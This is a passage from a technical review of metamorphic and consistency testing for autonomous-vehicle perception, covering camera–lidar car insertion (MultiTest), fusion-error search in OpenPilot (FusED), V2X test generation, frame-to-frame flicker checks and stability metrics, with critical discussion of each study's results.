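Many automated vehicles combine a camera with a lidar, so a tester who adds a car to the input has to edit both recordings consistently. *MultiTest* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that inserts a 3D model of a car into a photograph and the matching lidar scan. The detector should then find the new car and keep its earlier detections. The tool exposed many missed cars in five detectors, but it relies on ground-truth labels, which a metamorphic relation does not require.

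### Four ways to combine two sensors

Gao and colleagues distinguish four types of sensor fusion:

- Early fusion merges the raw or lightly processed data before looking for objects.
- Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor's data and merges the resulting boxes.
- Deep fusion merges the features that networks extract from each sensor's data, usually at several stages.
- Weak fusion uses one sensor to guide the processing of the other. For example, a box in the image marks out a wedge of space, and the lidar detector searches only there.

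The systems tested were CLOCs (late fusion, 2020), EPNet (deep fusion, 2020), FConv (weak fusion, 2019), the lidar detector SECOND (2018) and the camera detector Cascade R-CNN (2018). On unedited KITTI data, all five had an AP between 89 and 91 for cars.

Suppose a tester pastes a car into the left lane of the photograph and the right lane of the lidar scan. No real street could produce both recordings, so the test has no correct answer. A late-fusion system might sensibly reject the lidar box because nothing in the image supports it. A weak-fusion system would search the left lane of the scan and find nothing. Either result would count as a missed car.

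Detectors for the two sensors also disagree on real data. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) sorted 0.4 million labelled objects from nuScenes, KITTI and Waymo by which sensors had detected them. Of the traffic cones, 16.8% were detected only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of the trucks. MultiTest inserts only cars, so it doesn't test the objects on which the sensors differ most.

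### One position, two renderings

MultiTest first looks for a place on the road for the new car. It uses CENet, a network that labels lidar points, to pick out the road. Earlier tools fitted a flat plane to the lidar points, and that plane can include pavements and central reservations. MultiTest joins the road points into a surface and samples positions and headings on it. It rejects a position if the new car's cuboid would contain points from another object.

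The cars come from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models. Gao and colleagues removed damaged files and unusual vehicles such as racing cars, which left 1,674 of 3,483 models.

For the lidar scan, the tool uses ray casting with the settings of KITTI's sensor, then removes a few points at random and adds a little noise. For the photograph, it converts the car's position from lidar to camera coordinates and renders the model in Blender, a 3D graphics program, using the real camera's calibration. Another network adjusts the colours to suit the scene.

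Both renderings have to account for objects in front of and behind the car. In the scan, the tool removes points that the new car would hide. In the photograph, it compares how far each object's centre is from the camera and lets the new car cover only objects that are farther away. This can fail for a long lorry, whose rear may be much closer to the camera than its centre.

If the new car hides more than 90% of an existing object, the tool marks that object "don't care" and leaves it out of the evaluation. This prevents the most obvious false alarms, but a car that is 85% hidden still counts. If that car originally had 70 lidar points, it would keep only about 10, so a detector that misses it may not be at fault.

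### The relation and the search for failures

Let x be the original pair of recordings, T(x) the edited pair and b the correct box for the new car. The relation is D(T(x)) = D(x) ∪ {b}, the same as for inserting a car into a lidar scan alone. Like CooTest, MultiTest uses a criterion based on AP instead of strict equality.

Most random positions cause no trouble, so MultiTest searches for harmful ones. It gives each edited scene a fitness score:

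Fitness = 0.5·M + 0.25·F + 0.25·L

M adds 1 − d/d_max for each missed object, where d is the object's distance and d_max is the lidar's maximum range. F adds the same amount for each false detection, multiplied by the detector's confidence. In both, errors close to the vehicle count most, because they are most likely to cause a collision or sudden braking. L is 1 minus the IoU of the worst-placed box.

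For example, let d_max be 100 metres. A missed car at 20 metres makes M = 0.8. A false detection at 50 metres with a confidence of 0.6 makes F = 0.3, and a worst IoU of 0.6 makes L = 0.4. The fitness is 0.4 + 0.075 + 0.1 = 0.575.

The tool tries up to five positions for a car. Whenever an insertion raises the score, it keeps the edited scene and builds on it, adding up to three cars in all. The score can also rise without a new error, if the worst box drifts a little further. In a separate trial on 50 scenes, the tool inserted one car in 70% to 92% of them, depending on the detector, but three cars in only 28% to 60%.

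### Whether the recordings look real and agree

To measure agreement between the sensors, Gao and colleagues projected each inserted car's lidar box onto the photograph and calculated its IoU with the car's image box. They also used a trained network to extract features from the edited images and scans, and measured how far these differed from the features of real ones.

| Method | Difference from real images | Difference from real scans | Agreement between sensors |
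|---|---|---|---|
| MultiTest | 86.9 | 88.9 | 0.82 |
| Rendered car, random position | 91.3 | 111.1 | 0.83 |
| Car copied from another KITTI scene | 107.6 | 115.6 | 0.30 |
| MetaOD for images plus TauLiM for lidar | 65.6 | 133.6 | 0.01 |

The score of 0.01 is unsurprising because MetaOD and TauLiM choose their positions independently. Copying a car from another scene is a more demanding comparison. It fails because a tester who rotates the car's lidar points to a new heading cannot rotate the car in the photograph to match. MultiTest's 0.82 is probably close to the best possible score, since the corners of a cuboid stick out beyond a car's rounded outline.

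MetaOD's images were closer to real ones, but it inserts only one object. With one car, MultiTest's difference was 62.5, slightly better than MetaOD's.

Sixteen people, seven of them with more than two years' experience in automated driving, also ranked four methods on 20 scenes. They ranked MultiTest first for its images, its lidar scans and the agreement between the two. The other three methods used random positions, copied cars or both, so ranking above them doesn't show that MultiTest's scenes could pass for real ones.

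### Errors in the five detectors

Gao and colleagues started from 200 KITTI scenes and repeated each experiment five times. They counted an object as missing if no detected box overlapped it, and as misplaced if the IoU was above 0 but no more than 0.5. A false detection is a box that overlaps no labelled object. Each cell in the table below gives the result of the guided search, then the result of random insertion.

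| Detector | Boxes | Missing | Misplaced | False | Fall in AP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet | 3D | 49 / 31 | 11 / 9 | 9 / 10 | 10.3 / 0.5 |
| FConv | 3D | 178 / 135 | 86 / 83 | 81 / 65 | 32.3 / 20.3 |
| CLOCs | 3D | 153 / 90 | 24 / 25 | 39 / 38 | 22.6 / 5.8 |
| SECOND (lidar only) | 3D | 51 / 34 | 21 / 23 | 71 / 67 | 26.0 / 9.2 |
| EPNet | 2D | 12 / 5 | 7 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 2.8 / 1.9 |
| FConv | 2D | 96 / 75 | 70 / 50 | 4 / 1 | 24.3 / 16.9 |
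| CLOCs | 2D | 121 / 69 | 22 / 21 | 1 / 1 | 16.6 / 6.2 |
| Cascade R-CNN (camera only) | 2D | 90 / 75 | 80 / 56 | 3 / 1 | 30.1 / 21.0 |

Guidance mainly exposed more missing objects, on average 108 in 3D compared with 72 without it. It hardly changed the number of misplaced 3D boxes. The printed formula for L may explain this. It takes the maximum over every pair of labelled and detected boxes, including boxes around different cars, which have an IoU of 0. If the software does the same, L equals 1 in almost any scene with two cars and cannot guide the search.

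Adding a camera doesn't guarantee fewer misses. With random insertion, which isn't tailored to any detector, CLOCs missed 90 objects in 3D and the lidar-only SECOND missed 34. But CLOCs had fewer false detections, 38 compared with SECOND's 67. Gao and colleagues ignored detections with a confidence below 0.5, so late fusion could cause both differences by lowering the confidence of lidar boxes that the camera doesn't support. EPNet was the most stable, though one detector of each type is too few to rank the types of fusion.

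There are almost no false 2D detections, partly because of how they are defined. In a busy photograph, a wrong box usually overlaps a labelled car, so it counts as misplaced rather than false. Similarly, a missed car doesn't count as missing if a neighbouring car's box overlaps it.

The counts also combine missed existing cars with missed inserted ones. A missed inserted car is weaker evidence of a fault because the detector may be reacting to the rendering. The 90% rule covers existing objects, but Gao and colleagues don't state whether it also covers a new car when the tool inserts it. If it doesn't, the search could favour positions where a van hides almost all of the new car, since every miss raises the fitness.

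### How far the test needs ground truth

MultiTest starts with the human labels for the original scene, adds a label for each inserted car, and compares the detector's output with the combined list. The fitness score and the error counts both use these labels, so in practice the tool checks D(T(x)) against ground truth rather than against D(x).

The labels reveal consistent mistakes that the relation alone would miss, and people only have to label the original scenes. But a company with thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings could not use the tool as published.

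Because the results are checked against labels, the counts can also include errors the detector was already making before the edit. There were probably few of these. No detector missed more than 23 objects in tests that combined MetaOD and TauLiM, presumably on the same scenes. If the original scenes had contained many more misses, they should have appeared in those tests too.

A version without human labels would be fairly easy to build. The tool places the new car itself, so b is available without labelling, and the detector's output on the original scene could replace the labels for everything else. The tester would then match boxes between the two outputs and check by hand whether the lost objects were real. The occlusion steps also need the positions of existing objects, which could come from the detector's output too. But if the detector had missed a pedestrian who should be in front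 of the new car, the tool might paint the car over them.

### Retraining on the edited scenes

Gao and colleagues generated 1,000 tests for each detector, added 200 of them to its training data and retrained it. Mean AP on the other 800 rose from 69.1 to 86.2, a gain of 17 points, which they report as a 24% relative gain. Retraining on randomly inserted cars instead raised it to 84.1, so the guided search contributed only about 2 points.

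As with TigAug's traffic lights, the detectors may partly have learned to recognise the tool's own edits. Cascade R-CNN's result suggests this, because retraining raised its score on edited scenes from 60.2 to 94.9, above the 90.2 it had scored on ordinary KITTI images before retraining. Gao and colleagues report no scores for the retrained detectors on unedited scenes.

### Crashes caused by OpenPilot's fusion

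MultiTest can show that a fusion system makes mistakes, but not whether the fusion step causes them. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, tried to isolate that step. Their tool, FusED, tests OpenPilot 0.8.5, a driver-assistance system that uses late fusion of camera and radar data to follow the vehicle ahead. It works in three steps:

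1. If the car is moving slowly and the radar detects a vehicle close ahead, OpenPilot uses the nearest radar reading.
2. Otherwise, if the camera software's confidence in a vehicle ahead is not above 50%, OpenPilot assumes that there is none.
3. If the confidence is higher, OpenPilot uses the radar reading that best matches the camera's estimate, or the estimate itself if no reading matches.

In one simulation, a car blocked the road after a collision. The radar located it accurately, but the camera software's confidence was 49.9%, so OpenPilot ignored the car and drove into it.

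FusED runs OpenPilot in the CARLA simulator, which supplies the true position and speed of the vehicle ahead. It searches for traffic scenes in which the car OpenPilot is driving comes close to a collision and the fusion step often fails. The fusion step fails when at least one sensor's reading is within 4 metres lengthwise, 1 metre sideways and 2.5 metres per second of the true values, but the fused result is not.

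Zhong and colleagues then replayed each crash with a different fusion rule, which always picks the sensor reading closest to the truth. If the crash no longer happened, they attributed the original crash to fusion. This only works if an unchanged replay gives the same result, so they removed the variable delays between OpenPilot and the simulator. When they reran 100 scenes with a crash and 100 without, all 200 ended as before.

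FusED found more than 150 fusion errors in total with OpenPilot's own rules and with an alternative based on a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements. Its search found 23% to 65% more errors than the better of two simpler searches.

The attribution is less conclusive than it looks, because the replacement rule uses the ground truth, which no real system has. When the camera and radar disagree, even a reasonable rule will sometimes use the wrong sensor. A crash can also disappear just because the car arrives a moment later. Replaying the crashes with a different but no better rule would show how often they disappear for this reason.

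A repair that uses only the sensors' data is better evidence. Zhong and colleagues modified the Kalman filter method to consider vehicles moving sideways towards the car's lane. The modified method prevented 137 of 182 distinct crashes when it was used during the last 2.5 seconds before each crash. They tested it only on crashes they had already found, so the results don't show whether it would also make the car brake for vehicles that never enter its lane.

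FusED changes the software and keeps the scene the same, whereas a metamorphic test does the opposite. A tester could combine the two by inserting a car with MultiTest and comparing the fused output with the detections from each sensor alone. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) deals with faults in the sensors themselves.

### Scans shared between vehicles

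Vehicles can also exchange sensor data by radio, which is known as vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. A car can then detect a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry using data from an oncoming vehicle. These systems use early, late or intermediate fusion. In intermediate fusion, vehicles share features extracted from each scan.

Guo and colleagues' CooTest, whose weather tests appear above, also simulates communication faults. The table shows the resulting relative drop in AP for six detectors.

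| Fault | Fall in AP |
|---|---|
| Random values replace part of the shared features | 20.3% |
| Random values replace whole feature channels | 16% |
| Data arrive up to 300 milliseconds late | 8.3% |
| Vehicles misjudge their relative position by up to 0.2 metres and 2 degrees | 1.8% |

Invariance is a demanding relation when shared data arrive late. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 4.2 metres in 300 milliseconds, almost its own length, so its position in the shared data is wrong. The receiving vehicle can correct for this only if it knows the delay and estimates the car's speed. Guo and colleagues separately count the cars that a vehicle detects alone but loses after receiving shared data, and this count is therefore clearer evidence of a fault. Misjudged positions may have had only a small effect because the V2V4Real recordings used for training already contain positioning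 errors.

CooTest leaves the traffic unchanged. *Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) followed it with V2XGen, which inserts and deletes vehicles. An inserted car must be on the road from every cooperating vehicle's viewpoint, and at least one of those vehicles must have a view of it that is less than 90% blocked. V2XGen then casts rays from each vehicle's lidar separately, so one scan may contain the car's front and another its side.

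To delete a car, V2XGen removes its points and fills in the road behind it. If the car was hiding part of another vehicle, the tool replaces that vehicle with a complete model of the same size. Under the relation, the detector should still detect the replaced vehicle, but because that vehicle is now artificial, missing it is weaker evidence of a detector error than missing an unaltered one. V2XGen also moves, turns and resizes vehicles by deleting them and inserting new versions.

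The fitness score gives more weight to missed objects that are hidden or distant for the receiving vehicle but easy for its partners to detect. If an object is 90% hidden from the receiving vehicle and 10% hidden from its only partner, a miss adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the part of the score for hidden objects.

Guo and colleagues kept 15% of the generated scenes and counted the missed objects that were at least partly hidden from the receiving vehicle. With guidance, the six detectors missed an average of about 1,880 such objects, compared with 550 in randomly chosen scenes. But the guided scenes also contained more hidden objects, so the share missed rose less, from 23% to 37%. For objects more than 50 metres away, guidance also raised the share missed by every detector, to between 25% and 38%. Some of these misses may be unavoidable, because the count can include objects that no partner saw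 clearly.

Like MultiTest, V2XGen loads ground-truth labels before it edits a scene. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Guo and colleagues also tested the retrained detectors on unedited recordings, where AP rose by an average of 6.4%. But these recordings seem to include the ones V2XGen used to make the retraining scenes, so the increase may not be good evidence of a real improvement. The retraining scenes came from half of the original test set, and the detectors' scores before retraining are within 0.1 points of those that CooTest reports for the whole set.

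### Generating both recordings together

Generative models can now edit the camera image and the lidar scan in one step. *MObI* needs only a reference photograph of the object and a cuboid that marks where it should go, so a tester can insert objects that aren't in any library of 3D models.

The results are less exact than a rendering. When *MObI* regenerated cars in their original positions, BEVFusion's average position error rose from 0.15 to 0.30 metres, and its heading error rose from about 1 to 9 degrees. A relation that requires the detector to find the new car in the right place has to allow for errors of this size. The model can also alter background objects that overlap the edited area, which could produce false alarms for the cars next to the new one.

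*MultiEditor*, by Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025), uses a 3D model of the vehicle to guide the generation of both the image and the lidar scan. It scored 3.16 on a measure of how well the depths in the image and the scan agree, where lower is better, compared with 11.34 for two single-sensor generators used together. The shared 3D model seems to account for most of this advantage, because the score worsened only to 3.20 without the exchange of information between the generator's image and lidar halves. MultiTest also derives both recordings from one 3D model in one position.

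*Sensor2Sensor* (2026) generates lidar scans together with video from several cameras. The lidar points line up with the objects in the video, but the other vehicles may change too, as in AutoMT's videos.

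## Requiring detections to persist from one frame to the next

If a detector reports a car in one video frame and again two frames later, the car was also there in between, so the detector should report it in the middle frame too. The car's box shouldn't move farther between frames than a car can drive in that time, and its label shouldn't change to "pedestrian". A tester can check these requirements without pasting in cars or simulating rain, because the changed input is the same street a fraction of a second later.

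### Why this is still a metamorphic relation

In the earlier cases, the tester makes the follow-up input and so knows what has changed, but with video the tester knows only that little can have changed between frames. The car may have braked or turned slightly, so the tester can calculate the area where the detector's box should be, but not the exact box.

In a later survey, Chen and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a necessary property that links several inputs and their expected outputs. Under this definition, the tester doesn't have to make one input by editing another, and the relation doesn't have to be an equation. *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Luu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three inputs to a shortest-path program, where the distance from A to B can't be greater than the distance from A to C plus the distance from C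 to B. *A Sequential Metamorphic Testing Framework for Understanding Automated Driving Systems* (2022) also describes selecting groups of test inputs according to a relation. For video, the input part of the relation is that the frames come from the same camera in quick succession, and the output part limits how much the boxes may change between frames.

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) lists "cars should not flicker" as a physical constraint and puts added noise and inserted cars in a separate category, "perturbation". A tester who inserts a car can work out what it hides, but in a real video a van may drive in front of a pedestrian without the tester knowing. Persistence between frames is therefore a necessary property only while the object stays visible.

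### A flicker check

Let p₁ and p₃ be a car's detected positions on the road in frames 1 and 3, and let Δt be the time between consecutive frames. At constant speed, the car would be at the midpoint, m = (p₁ + p₃)/2, in frame 2. If it brakes or accelerates steadily at a rate a, it will be a·Δt²/2 away from m. The check therefore requires a box of the same class in frame 2 whose distance from m is at most

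½ · a_max · Δt² + ε

where a_max is the hardest plausible braking and ε allows for the detector's ordinary position errors.

At 10 frames a second, braking at 8 metres per second squared moves a car's position in frame 2 only 4 centimetres from the midpoint of its positions in frames 1 and 3. If each detected position can be wrong by 20 centimetres, ε has to allow another 40 centimetres, because the errors in frame 2 and in the midpoint can point in opposite directions. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 2.78 metres from frame 1 to frame 3, so the detector should report it in frame 2 between 0.95 and 1.83 metres from its starting position. A box at 2.5 metres would be a violation, and so would a missing box.

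A check on only two frames has to be much looser, because the tester can't tell from two frames how fast the detected car is going. If the tester allows speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour, a box may move 3.6 metres per frame, so a parked car could appear to jump 3 metres without breaking the rule. In both versions, the tester has to subtract the test vehicle's own movement first.

A low frame rate weakens the check. At two frames a second, the allowance for braking grows from 4 centimetres to 1 metre. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour also moves 6.9 metres between frames, so the tester could easily confuse it with the car behind. Kang and colleagues left the flicker check out of their nuScenes tests because they had only two frames a second.

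Some gaps in detection are legitimate because something hides the object. A van 5 metres long that passes at 50 kilometres an hour hides a pedestrian for about 0.36 seconds, or three to four frames at 10 frames a second. A lamp post can hide the same pedestrian for a single frame. The tester can ignore a gap if another detected box covers the expected position, but this fails if the detector also missed the van, or if the obstruction is something the detector has no class for, such as a hedge.

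Objects at the edge of the image can move out of view and back in as the car goes over a bump, so the tester should exclude boxes that touch the border. Near the limit of a lidar's range, another car may return five points in one scan and none in the next. The tester can count the points at the expected position, as in the weather tests, to check whether there was anything to detect.

The check also misses any object that the detector loses permanently. If a detector loses a pedestrian after frame 1 and never detects them again, frame 3 contains no detection, so the rule doesn't require one in frame 2.

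### How often an alarm is right

Kang and colleagues call their checks *model assertions*. Each is a short function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score when something is probably wrong. For video, the tester chooses a time T, and an object may either appear or disappear within any T seconds, but not both. The *flicker* check catches objects that vanish briefly, and the *appear* check catches objects that exist only briefly, which are often ghosts. Two other checks work on single frames. *Multibox* flags three vehicles whose boxes overlap heavily, and *agree* flags lidar boxes that don't match any camera box.

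They ran the first three checks on night-time video of a street, with the SSD camera detector trained on still photographs from COCO. They ran *multibox* and *agree* on nuScenes, with the same camera detector and a PointPillars lidar detector. They then examined 50 randomly chosen alarms from each check. The intervals below use Wilson's formula, as for the Apollo lidar tests.

| Check | Alarms with a detector error | 95% interval |
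|---|---|---|
| Flicker | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Appear | 88% | 76% to 94% |
| Multibox | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Agree | 98% | 90% to 100% |

The other *flicker* and *appear* alarms came from mistakes in the code that links boxes between frames. The table gives the share of alarms that were right, but not the share of the detector's errors that the checks found.

The checks also caught high-confidence mistakes, up to about the 94th percentile of confidence among all boxes. A tester who reviews only low-confidence detections would miss these mistakes.

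A failed check can also be used to correct the detector's output, by filling a gap with the average of the boxes before and after it. Kang and colleagues retrained SSD on 1,000 frames with such automatic labels, 750 of which had failed the flicker check. Its mAP on video from a different day rose from 34.4 to 49.9. However, the training and test frames show the same street, and the retrained detector was compared only with the original, so some of the gain may come from training on that street rather than from the corrected gaps.

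### Finding missed cars with a tracker

Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) found in *Failing to Learn* that these alarms became more reliable as detectors improved, even though legitimate gaps might be expected to make up a larger share of them. They used a tracker that can follow a patch of the image even when the detector reports nothing there. They recorded a suspected miss whenever no detection overlapped a tracked car with an IoU of at least 0.5.

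A random forest then classified each suspected miss as real or false, using 12 features such as the size and position of the tracked box and its overlap with other boxes. Ramanagopal and colleagues trained it on 12 sequences from a video game, then tested it on 92 other game sequences and on real KITTI recordings. The AP scores below measure how well each method picks out real misses. "Flag all" treats every suspected miss as real.

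| Detector | Flag all: game | Flag all: KITTI | With random forest: game | With random forest: KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| RRC | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

RRC was the most accurate of the three detectors and SSD the least. Weaker detectors probably produce more ghosts and duplicate boxes, which the tracker then follows as if they were real cars. With these detectors, these errors seem to have outweighed the effect of legitimate gaps.

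The score of 0.94 covers only the suspected misses, so it doesn't mean that the method finds 94% of all missed cars. A car that the detector never finds doesn't start a track, so it isn't among the suspected misses. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that crowded scenes and heavily hidden objects also cause trouble.

They also compared the two images from a stereo camera, shifting each box from the right image to its expected place in the left one and checking whether the detector found the car there. A detector can miss a car in the left image for several seconds and still find it in the right one. On KITTI with RRC, the tracker comparison flagged 1,335 misses and the stereo comparison 1,509, but only 493 appeared in both lists, so a tester with a stereo camera gains a lot by running both.

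The method needs no labels once the random forest is trained, so it can process long recordings. Ramanagopal and colleagues mapped the suspected misses in Oxford and found several junctions with about twice the error rate of others that looked similar.

### Writing the requirement as a formula

Requirements in plain language can be ambiguous. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) gives one in which a new object must get a class within 1 second, "after which the object does not change class until it disappears". The paper links this requirement to the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, where the sensors detected the pedestrian but the software didn't settle on one class and so couldn't predict the pedestrian's path.

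In one KITTI example from Hekmatnejad and colleagues, the software changes an object's class from cyclist to pedestrian 0.08 seconds into the clip. They count this as a violation because the object had already received a class. But someone could also read the sentence as giving the software a full second to settle on a class, which would allow the change, so a formula has to specify which reading applies.

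Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) is a language for such formulas. According to *PerceMon* (2021), a TQTL formula can fix a moment in time, refer back to it later, and make statements about all the objects in a frame, including their tracking numbers, classes and confidence scores. The PerceMon tool checks perception output against similar formulas while the system is running.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues' Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) can describe where objects are in relation to one another, which TQTL can't. An STPL formula can require a car's box to overlap its own earlier position by at least 10% for three frames, or every cuboid to contain at least one lidar point.

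The three-frame rule can be written in STPL as

□ ∀a@x. ( ○○ ∃c. (c = a) → ○ ∃b. (b = a ∧ C(b) = C(a)) )

The symbols have these meanings:

- □: in every frame
- ∀a@x: for every object a in the current frame, x
- ○: in the next frame (○○ is the frame after that)
- ∃b: there is an object b
- b = a: b has the same tracking number as a
- C(a): the class of a

In words, if an object is present now and two frames from now, it must also be present in the next frame, with the class it has now. Adding the condition Dist(a, CT, b, CT) ≤ 40 inside the last bracket would also require the centre of the box to move no more than 40 pixels. The last two frames of a recording have no frame two steps ahead, so the "if" part is false and the rule is satisfied automatically.

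The formula relies on tracking numbers, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that a tracker has already given each object a unique one. Suppose a cyclist is object 7, disappears for one frame and returns as object 12. The formula is satisfied because there is no object 7 two frames later, even though the detector has flickered. Kang and colleagues' *appear* check would catch the error if object 7 or object 12 lasted less than T seconds. Otherwise, the tester has to match boxes by position instead of number.

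Labels made by human annotators can also break such rules. Hekmatnejad and colleagues treated labels from public driving datasets as if they were a detector's output and found inconsistencies.

### Brightening part of Apollo's camera image

Zhang and colleagues' 2023 tests of Apollo's camera software combined an edit with a comparison over several frames. Zhang's thesis describes the tests in full. The team tested a YOLO detector that Apollo used before version 7.0. According to Tang and colleagues, version 7.0 had been released by December 2021.

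Zhang and colleagues divided each image with a straight horizontal or vertical line so that the detected obstacles lay on one side, then brightened the other side. Their two relations require the detected obstacles to stay the same after the brightening, and when the brightened area grows or shrinks without touching the obstacles' boxes. They tested more than 2,000 images, with 20 ways of dividing the image and ten brightness levels.

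A program first compared the number of obstacles before and after the change. If the numbers matched, it cut each obstacle out of both images and counted a violation when the cut-outs had a similarity score below 0.8. Cut-outs also differ when a box shifts or grows, so some violations may be only small changes in position or size. The program didn't compare class labels.

Most violations occurred when the edge of the brightened area was close to an obstacle. In one image, a pedestrian was no longer detected. Zhang then selected the ten worst layouts and tested them on 1,000 follow-up images from the same recording. When the brightened area was the top 61% to 65% of the image, most of these layouts had violation rates above 40%. Because these were the worst layouts, the figure doesn't measure how often brightening causes errors in general.

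All ten brightness levels accounted for similar shares of the violations. If brightness itself were the problem, the stronger levels should have caused more of them. The cause may instead be something the edited images have in common, such as an unnaturally straight edge just above the traffic. Fading the brightness in would test this.

Zhang based the relations on the assumption that pixels outside an obstacle's box shouldn't affect YOLO's result. The network probably doesn't work this way, since its receptive field usually extends well beyond the box. But as with the stray lidar points, the relations are reasonable however the software works.

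For consecutive frames, Zhang gives the number of detected obstacles in seven frames of a one-second clip.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Brightened | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Apollo's tracker drops an object that goes undetected for three frames in a row, but the brightened clip doesn't show that this happened to any object. The number of detected obstacles falls in frames 1 and 2 but rises to five in frame 3, so the missing obstacle may have been detected again before the tracker dropped it. Showing that an object stayed undetected for longer would require matching the boxes from frame to frame.

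The detections in the unedited clip are at least as suspicious. The number of detected obstacles drops from four to two and then rises to five within three frames. Zhang excluded frames 5 to 7 from the comparison for this reason, and attributes the variation to a weakness that Zhou and colleagues had already found in the same camera software, which loses obstacles from one frame to the next. Objects may also have entered or left the picture. A flicker check on the original video, without brightening, could have distinguished between these explanations.

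### What a tracker hides

A tracker fills short gaps in the detections and smooths the boxes, so its output can look steady while the detector flickers. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) points out that tracking scores therefore conceal an unstable detector. A tester looking for detector faults should check the boxes before they reach the tracker. The flicker can still cause errors in later stages, for example by making a parked vehicle seem about to pull out.

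The tracker's own output needs different checks. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022), a review of tracking methods, describes *identity switching*, in which a tracker gives one object's number to another object or gives the same object a second number. Its causes include unstable detections, abrupt movement, and objects that look alike or hide one another.

Metamorphic relations can expose identity switches without labels. If a tester mirrors every frame of a video, the tracks should be mirrored too. Track numbers are arbitrary, so the tester has to allow for renaming. If car 1 in the original is car 5 throughout the mirrored video, the relation holds. If it is car 5 for six frames and car 8 for the next four, the tracker has switched the car's identity in only one version, so at least one output is wrong.

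Playing the video backwards is a less suitable test because many trackers wait for several detections before they report a new object and keep reporting it for a few frames after the last detection. Even a perfect track would therefore start and end in different frames when the video is reversed.

### Steady output that is wrong

Wang and colleagues measure how steady a detector is with a *Stability Index* (SI). For each object in two consecutive frames, they use ground truth to remove the object's real movement and then compare the two detected boxes:

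SI = SI_c × (SI_l + SI_e + SI_h)/3

SI_c is 1 minus the change in confidence, scaled to the detector's usual range of scores. The other three terms are IoUs that compare the boxes' locations, sizes (extents) and headings separately. The heading term, SI_h, is 0 if the headings differ by 45 degrees or more.

Suppose a detector places a car 4.5 metres long 20 centimetres too far forward in one frame and 20 centimetres too far back in the next. The two boxes are 40 centimetres apart, so SI_l is 4.1/4.9, or 0.84. If the size and heading don't change and the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the SI is 0.9 × (0.84 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.85. If the detector instead places the car a metre too far forward in both frames, and the size, heading and confidence don't change, the SI is a perfect 1. But each box has an IoU of only 0.64 with the real car and would count as a miss at the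 usual threshold of 0.7.

In Wang and colleagues' tests of 11 detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset, the more accurate detectors were usually steadier. The correlation between the SI and accuracy (an AP score that also takes heading into account), calculated from their figures, is 0.83 for vehicles and 0.90 for pedestrians. The main exception is TransFusion, the only detector that also uses camera images. It had the highest accuracy for vehicles, 79.0, but its SI of 82.3 was lower than that of a lidar detector with an accuracy of 75.0. Without TransFusion, the correlation for vehicles is 0.96. Wang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that accuracy and stability have no evident correlation.

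They also trained the lidar detector CenterPoint to make similar errors on the same object in two scans up to n frames apart, each flipped, rotated and scaled at random.

| Training | Vehicles: accuracy | Vehicles: SI | Pedestrians: accuracy | Pedestrians: SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.7 | 80.5 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| Two versions of one scan (n = 0) | 75.6 | 85.4 | 70.2 | 71.9 |
| Scans up to 16 frames apart | 74.5 | 86.0 | 67.8 | 73.1 |

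With n = 0, training never pairs scans from different moments. The detector learns only to give matching boxes for a scan and its rotated or flipped copy, which is the equivariance relation used as a training goal. This alone accounts for 4.9 of the 5.5 points gained in stability for vehicles. Detectors that pass rotation and flip tests may therefore also produce detections that flicker less on the road.

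Pairing scans that were further apart in time made the output slightly steadier but less accurate. For pedestrians, accuracy fell below that of the original detector. Wang and colleagues suggest that forcing the outputs to match over a longer interval reduces accuracy because an object's appearance in the scan can change considerably. A developer who measured only flicker would therefore choose the less accurate version.

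Smoothing doesn't correct a constant error either. *MoCA4D* (2026), which estimates and tracks 3D boxes from a single camera, examined 431,681 boxes from ten recordings and replaced one part of each box at a time with the true value. Errors in the centre had the largest effect on overlap, both before and after smoothing with a Kalman filter. A box could follow an object's movement accurately while being so far to one side that it hardly overlapped the object. Such an offset can't be found by comparing frames, only by checking against labels or a second sensor, as in Kang and colleagues' *agree* check.

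## Whether a violated relation leads to unsafe driving

A lidar detector violates an invariance relation whether it stops detecting a parked car behind the test vehicle or a pedestrian in front, but only the second error is likely to hurt anyone. In *Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing*, Speth, Trien and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to identify the dangerous errors automatically. In half a million tests, the usual check on box overlap found about 48,000 failures, while a check for boxes that had moved out of the vehicle's own lane found 342.

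### Checking whether a box leaves the lane

Speth and colleagues derived seven changes to lidar scans from interviews with industry experts about defects. Engineers can therefore trace each test to a defect that an expert named, which helps manufacturers justify their tests under industry standards. The team ran five lidar detectors on changed scans from two datasets.

With the overlap check, 48,000 tests (9.6%) failed, compared with 342 (about one in 1,460) with the lane check. At five minutes per failure, one person would need 4,000 hours, or about two working years, to review the overlap failures, but less than 29 hours to review the lane failures.

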